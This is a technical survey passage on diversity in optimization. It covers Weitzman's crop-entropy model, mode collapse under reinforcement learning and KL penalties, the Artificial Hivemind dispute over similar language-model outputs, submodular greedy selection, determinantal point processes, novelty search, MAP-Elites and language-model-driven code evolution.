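### Weitzman's crop model

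The entropy term can represent a risk rather than a preference. *Economic Profitability versus Ecological Entropy* (Weitzman, 2000) derives it from the risk that disease wipes out the world's crops. A widely grown crop gives parasites more room to evolve. Ecologists have found that the number of species on an island rises with its area raised to some power $z$, typically about 0.24 to 0.34, and Weitzman applied the same relation to the parasites living on a crop.

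Suppose crop $i$ grows on $B_i$ separate stands of equal size, so that in the long run $kB_i^z$ strains of pathogen attack it, where $k$ is a constant. Each strain has a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying any given stand. The probability that at least one does so is about $\varepsilon k B_i^z$. If stands fail independently, the whole crop disappears with this probability raised to the power $B_i$, and the probability that every crop disappears is the product over all crops. With $B$ stands in total and shares $q_i = B_i/B$, the logarithm of that product is

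$$B\log(\varepsilon k B^z) + zB\sum_i q_i \log q_i.$$

The first term doesn't depend on how the planner divides the land. The second term is $-zB$ times the entropy of the shares, so more entropy means a smaller chance of total failure. For example, if $z$ is 0.25 and there are twelve stands, planting four stands of each of three crops makes total failure 27 times less likely than planting all twelve with one crop.

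Weitzman then asked how to keep that risk low for a given economic value. The best shares of land follow the exponential formula, with each crop's marginal profit in place of its worth and a temperature that reflects how much society values security. Every crop gets some land, even one that loses money, because a crop grown on a very small scale attracts few pathogens and insures against disease at little cost. Weitzman considered this the model's most durable lesson. Individual farmers have no reason to follow it, because each bears only a negligible part of the disease risk they create. A tax on common crops and a subsidy for rare ones could correct this.

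In this model variety is only a hedge against disease, and without that risk the planner would grow only the most profitable crops. The entropy formula also assumes that failures are independent. Weitzman conceded that a pathogen which kills one strain is more likely to kill a close relative, and that the model would then need a more complicated version of entropy. In the running example, B would be poor insurance against a disease of A, but under the formula it is no worse than C.

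### Actions, paths and outcomes

A reinforcement learning system adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The usual objective is expected reward, in which the probabilities of outcomes replace shares. When people use the system many times, these probabilities also become shares of its actual output.

At every step, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the entropy of the policy's action choice, multiplied by a temperature, to the reward. If each action always has the same result in a given state, the step entropies add up to the entropy of the whole path, and the best policy takes each path with probability proportional to exp(total reward / temperature).

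Rewarding variety in paths can still leave outcomes uneven. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes a grid where 35 paths lead to one of two equally rewarded end points and 7 lead to the other. Maximizing reward plus path entropy makes the system reach the first end point five times as often as the second, whatever the temperature, while maximizing reward plus outcome entropy makes it reach both equally often. The extra paths work like the extra labels for A in the relabelling problem. For a language model, whose actions are words or parts of words, the corresponding danger is that it ends up with many ways of phrasing one idea.

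Many systems start from a reference model, such as a language model that has learned to predict text, and the objective penalizes straying from it. The usual penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference. If the reference gives outcome $i$ the probability $q_i$, and the reward is $r_i$, the best policy is

$$p_i \propto q_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}.$$

When every $q_i$ is equal, this reduces to the exponential solution. Suppose the reference model produces C 80 percent of the time and A and B 10 percent each. With $\beta = 1$ and the usual worths as rewards, the best shares are about 66 percent for A, 24 percent for B and 10 percent for C.

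*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* is the title of a 2025 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, and the formula shows how a KL penalty can fail to protect variety. If the reference is nine times as likely to give one of two equally good answers as the other, the best policy is too, at any $\beta$. And if $\beta$ is small relative to the rewards, slight differences in reward cause large differences in probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that scores one point higher than another becomes about 22,000 times as likely, even if the reference gives both the same probability.

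### Does expected reward cause mode collapse?

Mode collapse occurs when a trained system concentrates its outputs on a few of many equally good answers. Researchers first described it in image generators. In reinforcement learning, the proof for additive objectives explains part of it. That proof also applies to expected reward, so the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer. The proof doesn't cover ties, so something else must explain collapse when several answers score equally well.

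Sinha and colleagues locate it in the way learning works. In their model, a policy holds a score for each outcome and turns the scores into probabilities with the exponential formula at a temperature of 1. Training moves the scores in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. They prove that each score then changes at the rate

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward and the bracket is the outcome's advantage. The probability appears as a multiplier because the system samples common outcomes more often and so updates them more often. A common outcome with a positive advantage gains more than a rare one with the same advantage, which makes it more common still.

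This feedback loop can make one of two equally good options dominate. Suppose A and B are both worth 10, C is worth 6, and training starts with shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent. A and B have the same advantage, but A's score rises faster because its share is larger. By the time C has fallen to 1 percent, A has 71 percent and B has 28. When C reaches 0.01 percent, A has 94 percent, though this second stage takes roughly a hundred times as long as the first.

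But Sinha and colleagues claim more than the theorem supports. They write that collapse does not require unequal rewards, because the more likely outcome always gets a larger update. If every outcome has the same reward, though, every advantage is zero and so is every update, so under the exact dynamics the probabilities never change, whatever their starting values.

The outcome with the largest update at the start does not always win, although they also describe the loop as irreversible and say that this update fixes the winner. Let the shares be 1 percent A, 98 percent B and 1 percent C, with the usual worths. B's update is at first nearly twice A's. But C's share soon shrinks, the average reward climbs above 9, and B's advantage turns negative. A eventually takes almost the whole share, as it should under this objective. A real system that samples only a few outcomes at a time might lose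 A before that happens.

The paper's abstract gives a different law, under which the log ratio of two outcomes changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards. Under that law, A and B would keep their initial ratio. The multiplier therefore comes from a particular way of updating the scores, not from expected reward itself.

Sinha and colleagues also call collapse inevitable regardless of entropy terms, but their theorem covers only expected reward, and adding an entropy term with a fixed positive weight changes the objective. At a temperature of 1, the best policy in the running example has probabilities of 72, 27 and 1 percent, and exact training would converge to it. In practice, the weight may be too small or training may stop far from the optimum. In the grid with 35 and 7 paths, training with an entropy term sent nearly all samples to the first end point, a more lopsided split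 than is optimal under either entropy objective.

Chance can produce collapse even when all the good answers have exactly the same reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that policy gradient, a basic training method, amounts to training the model on its own correct answers if correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Suppose a model gives two correct answers equally often, and we refit it after every ten samples. If it happens to give six of one and four of the other, the next ten samples come from a 60/40 model, which has no tendency to return to 50/50. On average, the probability that two sampled answers differ falls by a tenth in each round. Smaller adjustments slow this process but don't stop it. Biologists call the same process genetic drift.

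Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to find routes through a network of 100 points. The variety of its routes kept falling even after it reached 100 percent accuracy on the training problems.

Imperfect rewards also break ties between equally good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. They found that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, agreed less with people on answers of similar quality than on the full set. If people like two answers equally but the reward model scores one higher, the system maximizes expected reward by always giving that one.

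### Dividing rewards by frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the multiplier by dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, a method they call inverse probability scaling. The score of outcome $i$ then changes at the rate $r_i - p_i R$, where $R$ is the sum of all the rewards. It stops changing when

$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{R}.$$

With the usual worths as rewards, the shares settle at 40, 36 and 24 percent, which is the logarithmic solution. This happens because the rates are exactly those of a system that climbs towards the maximum of $\sum_i r_i \log p_i$. The method replaces expected reward with an objective that has diminishing returns within each type, so it has that objective's weaknesses, such as giving most of the total to a large number of nearly worthless outcomes.

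The algorithm builds on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each answer to a problem against the others in its group. If twelve of sixteen answers are the same and the other four are a second answer, with a reward of 1 for each, the algorithm gives 1.33 to each copy of the common answer and 4 to each copy of the rare one, so each distinct answer gets 16 in total, however often it appears.

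On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, GRPO and a method called FlowRL concentrated on one region. Inverse probability scaling found all the regions, and its distance from the distribution proportional to reward was about a ninth of theirs. With four dimensions, the distance was only 29 percent smaller. The test favours inverse probability scaling because it is designed to reach that distribution and GRPO is not.

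Variety is easier to judge in HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite list of valid answers. One problem, for example, asks for causal diagrams that fit some observations. Sinha and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters and measured the fraction of the valid answers that its samples included:

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
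| Causal diagrams | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| Block structures | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Logical expressions | 10% | 11% | 61% |

These gains are large, but they are measured against other training methods, not the model before training, so they don't show how much variety ordinary training had destroyed. The causal result also depends on the settings. Sinha and colleagues tried fifteen combinations of group size and lower limit on the estimated probability, and the fraction ranged from 18 to 44 percent with no steady pattern. The table shows the best combination, but even the worst did slightly better than GRPO.

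In the third test, a model proposed drug molecules that should bind to a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19 and be easy to make. The method had a limited number of attempts, and its score was the number of distinct molecules above a quality threshold. On one task it found 1,580, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established method. On a harder task with a slightly lower threshold, it found 1,478 and REINVENT found one. Because REINVENT found only one, the gain on that task probably came from better search rather than more variety. Variety was useful in this test because a repeated molecule wastes an attempt.

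In all three tests, a computer can decide whether two outcomes are the same. If every answer in a group is slightly different, as with most prose, each has the same estimated frequency, and the method multiplies every reward by the same number. Someone must then decide which answers count as copies. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their frequency estimates become unreliable when the range of outcomes is large or continuous, and that the method does not directly apply to algorithms that rely on learned value estimates.

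### Other remedies

The penalty for straying from a reference model can use either direction of the KL divergence. The usual choice, the reverse KL divergence, averages over the new policy's outputs, so it mainly penalizes answers that the reference would rarely give. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference's outputs, so it penalizes the new policy for dropping answers that the reference gives. With a weight of 1 and a reference that gives the three types equal probability, the reverse penalty produces the familiar shares of 72, 27 and 1 percent. The forward penalty produces 70, 23 and 7 percent, because an inferior type's share falls roughly in proportion to one over its shortfall in reward, instead of exponentially.

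In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the forward penalty on mathematics and database queries, using language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning often makes a model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, a sign that it has lost alternative approaches. Models trained with the reverse penalty, or with none, solved only about 85 percent of the problems they could solve before training. The forward penalty improved both first-attempt and many-attempt success relative to GRPO.

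A forward penalty also preserves the reference model's mistakes, so Li and colleagues applied it only to problems that the original model nearly always solved and used no penalty on the rest. Part of the gain may therefore come from splitting the problems this way.

Under the reverse penalty, the exact optimum is proportional to $q_i e^{r_i/\beta}$. It keeps every answer that the reference gives, and equally rewarded answers keep their ratio, as they do under the forward penalty. Li and colleagues' claim that the reverse penalty in theory forces a policy towards a single likely solution is therefore too strong. The reverse divergence tends to pick one peak when the system cannot represent the target. For example, if we fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two separate peaks, the reverse divergence puts it on one peak, while the forward divergence spreads it over both peaks and the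 empty space between them.

The entropy objective minimizes the reverse divergence from a target proportional to $e^{r_i/T}$, while inverse probability scaling minimizes the forward divergence from a target proportional to $r_i$. A sufficiently flexible system with enough training reaches its target in either case, so the choice of target matters more than the direction of the divergence.

Generative flow networks, introduced by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, build an outcome step by step and aim at the same reward-proportional target. The possible paths are like pipes. The flow into each intermediate state must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into each finished outcome must equal its reward. At each step the system chooses a branch with probability proportional to its flow. In the running example, 25 units leave the start. If the first step separates C from A and B, 6 units go to C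 and 19 go to the branch with A and B, which the second step splits into 10 and 9. The final shares are 40, 36 and 24 percent. The number of paths to an outcome doesn't change its probability, because the total flow along those paths must equal its reward, so an outcome with 35 paths is as likely as an equally good one with 7.

According to Sinha and colleagues, such methods preserve variety well but tend to need extra networks or special training procedures. FlowRL, which adapts the idea to language models, did no better than GRPO in most of their tests, though Sinha and colleagues designed a competing method.

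Wang and colleagues recommend a different algorithm, Q-learning, which estimates how good each possible next step is. Two steps that lead equally well to the goal get equal estimates, so the policy can keep both. In their network problems, Q-learning preserved variety at full accuracy, while adding a reverse KL penalty to policy gradient preserved variety but reduced accuracy. Q-learning needed rewards for intermediate steps to avoid biased estimates. Wang and colleagues also note that developers rarely use Q-learning for language models.

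In mode-conditioned training, the designer gives the policy a label, such as "A", "B" or "C", and rewards it for a good answer of that kind. Somebody later picks the labels in whatever proportions they want, so the policy doesn't choose between modes. Maximizing expected reward then cannot eliminate a mode, since each label has its own best answer. But the policy can still give the same answer every time under a given label. The designer also needs a full list of the modes in advance, while the other methods need only some rule for when two outcomes are the same.

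### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Mode collapse is harder to measure in ordinary use, where nobody can list the good answers. Jiang and colleagues started with about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for close study. They sampled 50 answers to each request from more than 70 language models, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They measured the similarity between two answers as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. A value near 1 means that the texts are very alike.

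In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto when asked for one about wealth and self-help. Jiang and colleagues called the pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that exposure to such similar text could make human thought more uniform.

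Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions, they saw two main groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. They also tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing words that its designers expected to increase variety, but 61.2 percent of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

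Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results. They collected 50 metaphors on each of twelve topics from each of 15 more recent models, 9,000 answers in all, and also reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. The two dimensions of the original kind of picture captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in the new answers. A language model then read each of the 750 answers about time and recorded what it compared time to:

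| Comparison | New answers (15 models) | Original answers (43 models) |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns can add up to more than 100 percent because some answers offered several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that there is one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, which refutes the description of two clusters but hardly weakens the claim that the answers are alike. Of the 617 new answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, below the 2 that two equal clusters would give. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics, so the example overstates how uniform the models are in general.

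Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline is more damaging. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with randomly paired answers, whose similarity was only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how they identified different ideas. The 61.2 percent in the original study is two to three times as high, so some excess similarity remains.

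This stricter baseline may be too high. It uses only answers from language models, so a shared writing style would raise it and hide part of the sameness that Jiang and colleagues wanted to measure.

Schaeffer and colleagues also disagreed with Jiang and colleagues about the remedy. They quote Jiang and colleagues as concluding from the min-p test that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". They reply that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other changes that users or providers could make without retraining. The version of *Artificial Hivemind* online in October 2026 is more cautious. It describes the two groups in its figure as regions of a two-dimensional picture, presents the random pairs only as a guide to scale, and treats training as one part of a broader solution.

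Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings of the request, and all five increased the spread of the embeddings. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective number of dimensions that the answers occupied from 44 to 120. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the answers that the labelling model could classify to about 35 percent, but the proportion of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, from 20 to between 39 and 45 percent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and nobody checked whether the answers were good. Prompting therefore makes answers more spread out by the measure that Jiang and colleagues used, but the experiment doesn't establish that it produces more ideas.

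Nobody has yet measured how much people's answers to these requests vary. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, so models that keep using it may be faithfully reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of human answers through an online labour market, but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Jiang and colleagues also leave open whether the similarity comes from shared training texts, later training on human preferences, or models learning from each other's output. The experiments on reinforcement learning show that training can destroy variety and that a different objective can preserve it, but mostly in problems whose correct answers a computer can check and list. Applying the same remedies to metaphors or mottos would require a reliable way to judge when two answers express the same idea.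 Schaeffer and colleagues found that similarity between embeddings predicts this only modestly well.

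## Algorithms that select or search for diverse sets

The remedies in the previous section change how often a trained system gives each answer. We can instead leave the system unchanged, collect a pool of its answers and pick a varied set from the pool. Checking every set is rarely practical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items out of a hundred. For some objectives, though, a simple procedure always finds a fairly good set. If the pool is poor, other algorithms search for new items.

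### Coverage and submodular functions

Suppose a health service is choosing among three clinic sites to serve twelve villages. Sites Q and R would serve six villages each, with no overlap, so together they would serve all twelve. Site P would serve seven villages, three of Q's and four of R's.

If no clinic exists, opening Q adds six villages. If P is already open, Q adds only three. The number of villages served is a submodular function of the set of open sites, which means that an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Formally, whenever $S$ is contained in $T$ and $x$ is in neither,

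$$f(S\cup\{x\}) - f(S)\ \ge\ f(T\cup\{x\}) - f(T).$$

Nehring and Puppe's sum over features is a coverage function of this kind, with features in place of villages. The plain sum of worth meets the condition with equality, just as a linear function does for concavity. Weitzman's recursion can violate the condition, since adding the rhinoceros raised the value by 3 when the set held only the whale but by 4 when it held the whale and the shark.

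### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

The greedy algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the item that raises the value most. If the health service can afford two clinics and follows this algorithm, it opens P first, which serves seven villages, and then Q, which adds three while R would add two. P and Q serve ten villages. Q and R would have served twelve, but the algorithm never removes an item it has added.

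George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that the greedy result is always at least about 63 percent as good as the best possible set of the same size. Let $F^*$ be the value of the best set of $k$ items and $F$ the value of the greedy set so far. Adding all $k$ of the best items to the greedy set would raise its value to at least $F^*$, since extra items never lower the value. By submodularity, their joint gain is no more than the sum of their separate gains. At least one of them would therefore gain $(F^*-F)/k$ or more on its own, and the greedy choice gains at least as much. Each step closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, so after $k$ steps

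$$F \ \ge\ \Big[1-\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^k\Big]F^* \ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)F^* \approx 0.63\,F^*.$$

With two items the guarantee is 75 percent, and the clinics reach 83.

The proof also explains why the greedy order helps with the Noah's Ark problem. Noah found the right pair earlier by recalculating each species' score after every boarding, which is the greedy algorithm. If all items cost the same, the greedy order doesn't depend on the budget, so the guarantee holds whenever he stops.

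*Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions: the empty set is worth zero, adding an item never lowers the value, the function is submodular, and the only limit is on the number of items. If the function is only approximately submodular, the guarantee becomes $1-e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is 1 for a submodular function and smaller for one further from it. At $\gamma = 0.5$ that is 39 percent. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) covers functions whose value can fall somewhat as items are added. If growing a set always preserves at least a fraction $m$ of its value, the greedy result still reaches $m$ times 63 percent.

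*A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) notes that when items have unequal costs, the greedy algorithm no longer guarantees any fixed fraction of the optimal value. Suppose the budget is 100, one item costs 1 and is worth 2, and another costs 100 and is worth 100. Choosing by value per unit of cost takes the cheaper item first, which leaves too little for the other, so the total is 2 instead of 100. A common remedy is to take the better of the greedy set and the best single item.

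No algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee more than 63 percent of the best possible value for every submodular function, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a better guarantee when items overlap less. If every item keeps at least half of its stand-alone value no matter how many others are selected, the greedy algorithm guarantees at least 79 percent.

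### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets that favours good, varied ones. It needs only a quality for each item and a similarity for each pair, whereas coverage requires a list of features. According to *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012), Macchi introduced these processes in 1975 to model fermions, particles that cannot share the same state.

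*MO-PaDGAN* (2020), which uses such a process to train a generator of engineering designs, gives the probability of choosing a set $S$ as

$$P(S)\ \propto\ \Big(\prod_{i\in S} q_i^2\Big)\det(K_S),$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of item $i$ and $K_S$ is the table of similarities between the chosen items. The determinant is a single number calculated from that table. For two items with similarity $s$, it is $1-s^2$. In the running example, with quality equal to worth, a choice of two types gives:

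| Pair | Product of squared worths | Determinant | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8,100 | 0.19 | 1,539 | 19% |
| B and C | 2,916 | 0.99 | 2,887 | 36% |
| A and C | 3,600 | 0.99 | 3,564 | 45% |

Adding up worth would select A and B. Here C replaces the second-best type, although C is worth a third less, and it would still do so as long as it was worth more than about 3.9.

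Each type can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its worth, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to the similarity of the two types. The arrows for A and B are 26 degrees apart and span a parallelogram with an area of 39.2. Those for A and C are 84 degrees apart and span one with an area of 59.7. The score of each pair is the square of its area, and the score of three items is the square of a volume. The arrows for two exact copies point the same way and span no area, so the process never selects both.

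*PaDGAN* (2020) explains that the process would repeatedly choose similar high-quality items without the determinant, and that without the quality term it would choose a very varied set that might consist of low-quality outliers.

Relabelling has a smaller effect here than under diminishing returns within types. If somebody lists A twice, the highest-scoring pair is still one copy of A and C. But a random draw can now produce that pair in two ways, so its probability rises from 45 to 54 percent.

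Sets of different sizes are also hard to compare because the score depends on the unit of worth. With worths of 10, 9 and 6, the set of all three types scores 54,821, more than any pair. With the same worths expressed as 1, 0.9 and 0.6, all three together score 0.05, while A alone scores 1, the same as choosing nothing. The designer therefore has to fix the number of items or choose the unit deliberately. The logarithm of the score is submodular, so the greedy algorithm is a natural way to look for the best set, but its guarantee does not cover cases like this one, where adding an item can lower the score.

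### Novelty search

Greedy selection and determinantal processes choose from an existing pool of candidates, while evolutionary algorithms create their own. They keep a population of candidate solutions, make random changes (mutations) to some of them, score the results, and produce the next generation mainly from the high scorers. The scoring rule, called the fitness function, can cause the search to get stuck on a poor solution. Suppose a robot has to escape a maze and is scored on how close it gets to the exit. If a blind alley ends at a wall right next to the exit, robots that enter it score well, and the search keeps refining them instead of trying the longer route that leads out. Researchers call such a problem deceptive.

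Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that this is a fault of objectives themselves, and proposed to reward only novelty. Novelty search works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a descriptor, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this could be the place where it stopped.
2. The designer chooses a distance between descriptors.
3. Each new candidate gets a novelty score, its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates.
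4. The most novel candidates become parents of the next generation, and some of them go into the archive.
5. The search stops when a candidate happens to solve the task.

Suppose the maze is a single corridor, earlier robots stopped 1, 2, 3 and 9 metres along it, and $k$ is 2. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres has a novelty of 0.5, and one that stops at 7 metres has a novelty of 3. The second robot becomes a parent whether or not it stopped nearer to the exit.

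In Lehman and Stanley's experiments on maze navigation and two-legged walking, novelty search significantly outperformed search guided by the objective. They draw the "strange conclusion" that some problems are best solved by methods that ignore the objective. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps a search choose its first steps. *NOVELEAT* recounts a supporting experiment in which Kenneth Stanley and Brian Woolley took pictures that visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved and tried to evolve each one again, using it as an explicit target. The results never reached the sophistication of the originals.

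These results concern problems where good first steps score poorly. When every improvement in score leads towards the goal, ignoring the score discards useful information. Novelty search also works badly when the space of possible behaviours is very large.

### MAP-Elites

Lehman and Stanley later brought quality back by letting each candidate compete only with its neighbours. Their reason was that rewarding variety while judging everything on one scale amounts to racing butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, simplified the idea into an algorithm called MAP-Elites:

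1. The designer chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed.
2. The designer chooses a few descriptors, such as height and weight, and divides each into intervals. The combinations of intervals form a grid of cells.
3. The algorithm generates some random solutions, measures the performance and descriptors of each, and puts each into its cell. If several fall into one cell, only the best stays.
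4. It picks a random occupied cell, makes a changed copy of the solution there, and measures the copy.
5. If the copy's cell is empty, the copy moves in. If the cell is occupied, the copy replaces the occupant only if it performs better.
6. The algorithm repeats steps 4 and 5 until time runs out.

The result is a map of the best tall, heavy robot found, the best short, light robot, and so on. Some cells may stay empty because no such robot can exist or the search never found one. Each robot is compared only with others in its cell, so a slow but unusual robot is kept as long as nothing similar is faster. Mode-conditioned training of language models has the same structure, with a best answer for each label.

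Researchers often score a finished map by adding up the performance of the solutions in it. Only the best solution in each cell counts, so an exact copy of a solution adds nothing to the total, and neither does an inferior solution of the same kind. If performance is never negative, the total is a submodular function of the set of solutions found.

Mouret and Clune tested the algorithm on small neural networks that had to detect patterns on an eight-pixel retina. The descriptors were a network's total connection cost and how modular it was. Over 20 runs each, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and Lehman and Stanley's method with local competition on every measure, including the share of cells filled and the performance of the single best network. The last result surprised them because the conventional algorithm searched only for the best network. They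 attributed it to deception. The ancestors of good networks often came from distant parts of the map, so solutions that were mediocre overall led to better ones. Mouret and Clune called their data preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

An earlier study of soft robots shows a practical advantage of building a map instead of adding a bonus for variety. The goal was to find designs that used a stiff, bone-like material, but evolution rarely produced any. Rewarding bone might have made the search overuse it, and nobody knew in advance how much was useful. Treating the amount of bone as a descriptor avoids choosing a weight for that reward, because the map keeps the best robot found at each level of bone.

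### An early use: a robot that adapts to damage

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used an early version of the algorithm on a six-legged walking robot. Each gait, or way of walking, had 36 adjustable parameters. The descriptors were the proportion of time that each leg touched the ground, with five possible values per leg, giving 15,625 cells. Using a simulation of the undamaged robot, the algorithm filled about 13,000 cells, each with the fastest gait it found for that cell.

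Cully and colleagues then damaged the real robot, for example by removing a leg. The robot tried the most promising gait from the map, measured its speed, and adjusted its predictions for similar gaits. It stopped when a gait reached at least 90 percent of the best speed it still predicted for any other. In the four conditions with structural damage, the search took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. The new gaits were three to seven times as fast as a standard hand-designed gait on the same damaged robot.

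The map was useful because no single gait is best for every injury. When the robot lost a leg, the gaits that still worked well were mostly those that had used that leg least. Variety served as insurance, as rare crops do in Weitzman's model. Replacing the six descriptors with others, even six drawn at random from 63, gave qualitatively similar results. A direct search of the 36 parameters, without the map, found no working gait. This comparison shows that the map helped, but it doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of having thousands of gaits stored before the damage.

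### Language models as the source of new candidates

Random changes to a computer program usually break it. Since 2022 researchers have instead used language models, which can read a program and propose a sensible change. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs automatically. The system draws a parent program and several others as inspiration from a database, prompts a language model to propose changes to the parent, runs the new program, and stores it with its scores.

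The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands, which are groups of programs that evolve separately. In some systems, a few programs occasionally migrate between islands, so a good idea can spread without immediately taking over the whole population. *MadEvolve* (2026), a system for improving trading programs, uses five islands and sends a tenth of each island's best programs to a neighbour every five generations.

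AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm uses. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. A scheduling rule it found recovers on average 0.7 percent of the computing capacity of Google's data centres.

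Open-source systems followed, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and beating OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine under matched conditions.

Such results show that the systems work, but not that diversity is the reason. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. It did clearly worse without evolution, when every request to the language model started from the same initial program. But that version can't learn from earlier attempts, so a system that always improved its single best program would also beat it. AlphaEvolve also did worse when it used only the smaller of its language models, but this removed the more capable model as well as the mixture. Novikov and colleagues also found that optimizing several scores at once often improves the one that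 matters. They suggest this may be because programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied ideas.

### Tests of what diversity contributes

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, came closer to isolating the effect of diversity. A harness is the set of rules for choosing which earlier programs a model works from. They began with a greedy harness, in which the model always modifies the best program so far, then added OpenEvolve's components step by step. They compared 30 harnesses on three mathematical problems with four language models, giving every harness the same number of attempts and generating more than 3.1 million programs.

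For each harness they calculated the probability that its best result in five runs would beat the greedy harness's best of five on at least seven of the twelve combinations of model and problem:

| Harness | Probability |
|---|---|
| Best program, but a random earlier one 20 percent of the time | 0.914 |
| Full OpenEvolve, with MAP-Elites and several islands | 0.033 |

Choosing among several high-scoring programs instead of taking the top one gave no significant gain on any combination. The harness with occasional random choices looked best, but after correcting for the number of harnesses tested, its advantage could easily be due to chance. A little randomness may help, but the elaborate methods for maintaining diversity seem to have hurt.

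This evidence comes from one implementation and short runs. Each run allowed between 160 and 1,600 attempts, whereas AlphaEvolve uses thousands, and a greedy search may take more than 1,600 attempts to get stuck. The language models had at most 120 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues also did not measure the effect of MAP-Elites alone, because they added it together with the inspiration programs, after moving the budget from many attempts per step to more steps.

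The same study found a clearer benefit from variety among the search methods themselves. With a budget of five full runs, repeating one randomly chosen harness gave an average score of 82.5 percent, and running five randomly chosen harnesses once each gave 84.5. Repeating the greedy harness five times gave 84.4, so variety mostly protected against choosing a bad harness. The best strategy started twelve runs with different harnesses, stopped the weakest at three checkpoints and finished only one, for a score of 85.8.

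Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The first method asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, good or bad, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Because the second method doesn't rank programs, it keeps a varied set of examples by default, so its success is evidence against elaborate selection more than against variety. The researchers could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, so chance may explain some of the differences.

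A problem's formulation mattered more than the search method. On one inequality, every method reached a bound of 0.3521, compared with an earlier record of 0.3523. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of solutions, every method reached 0.3482.

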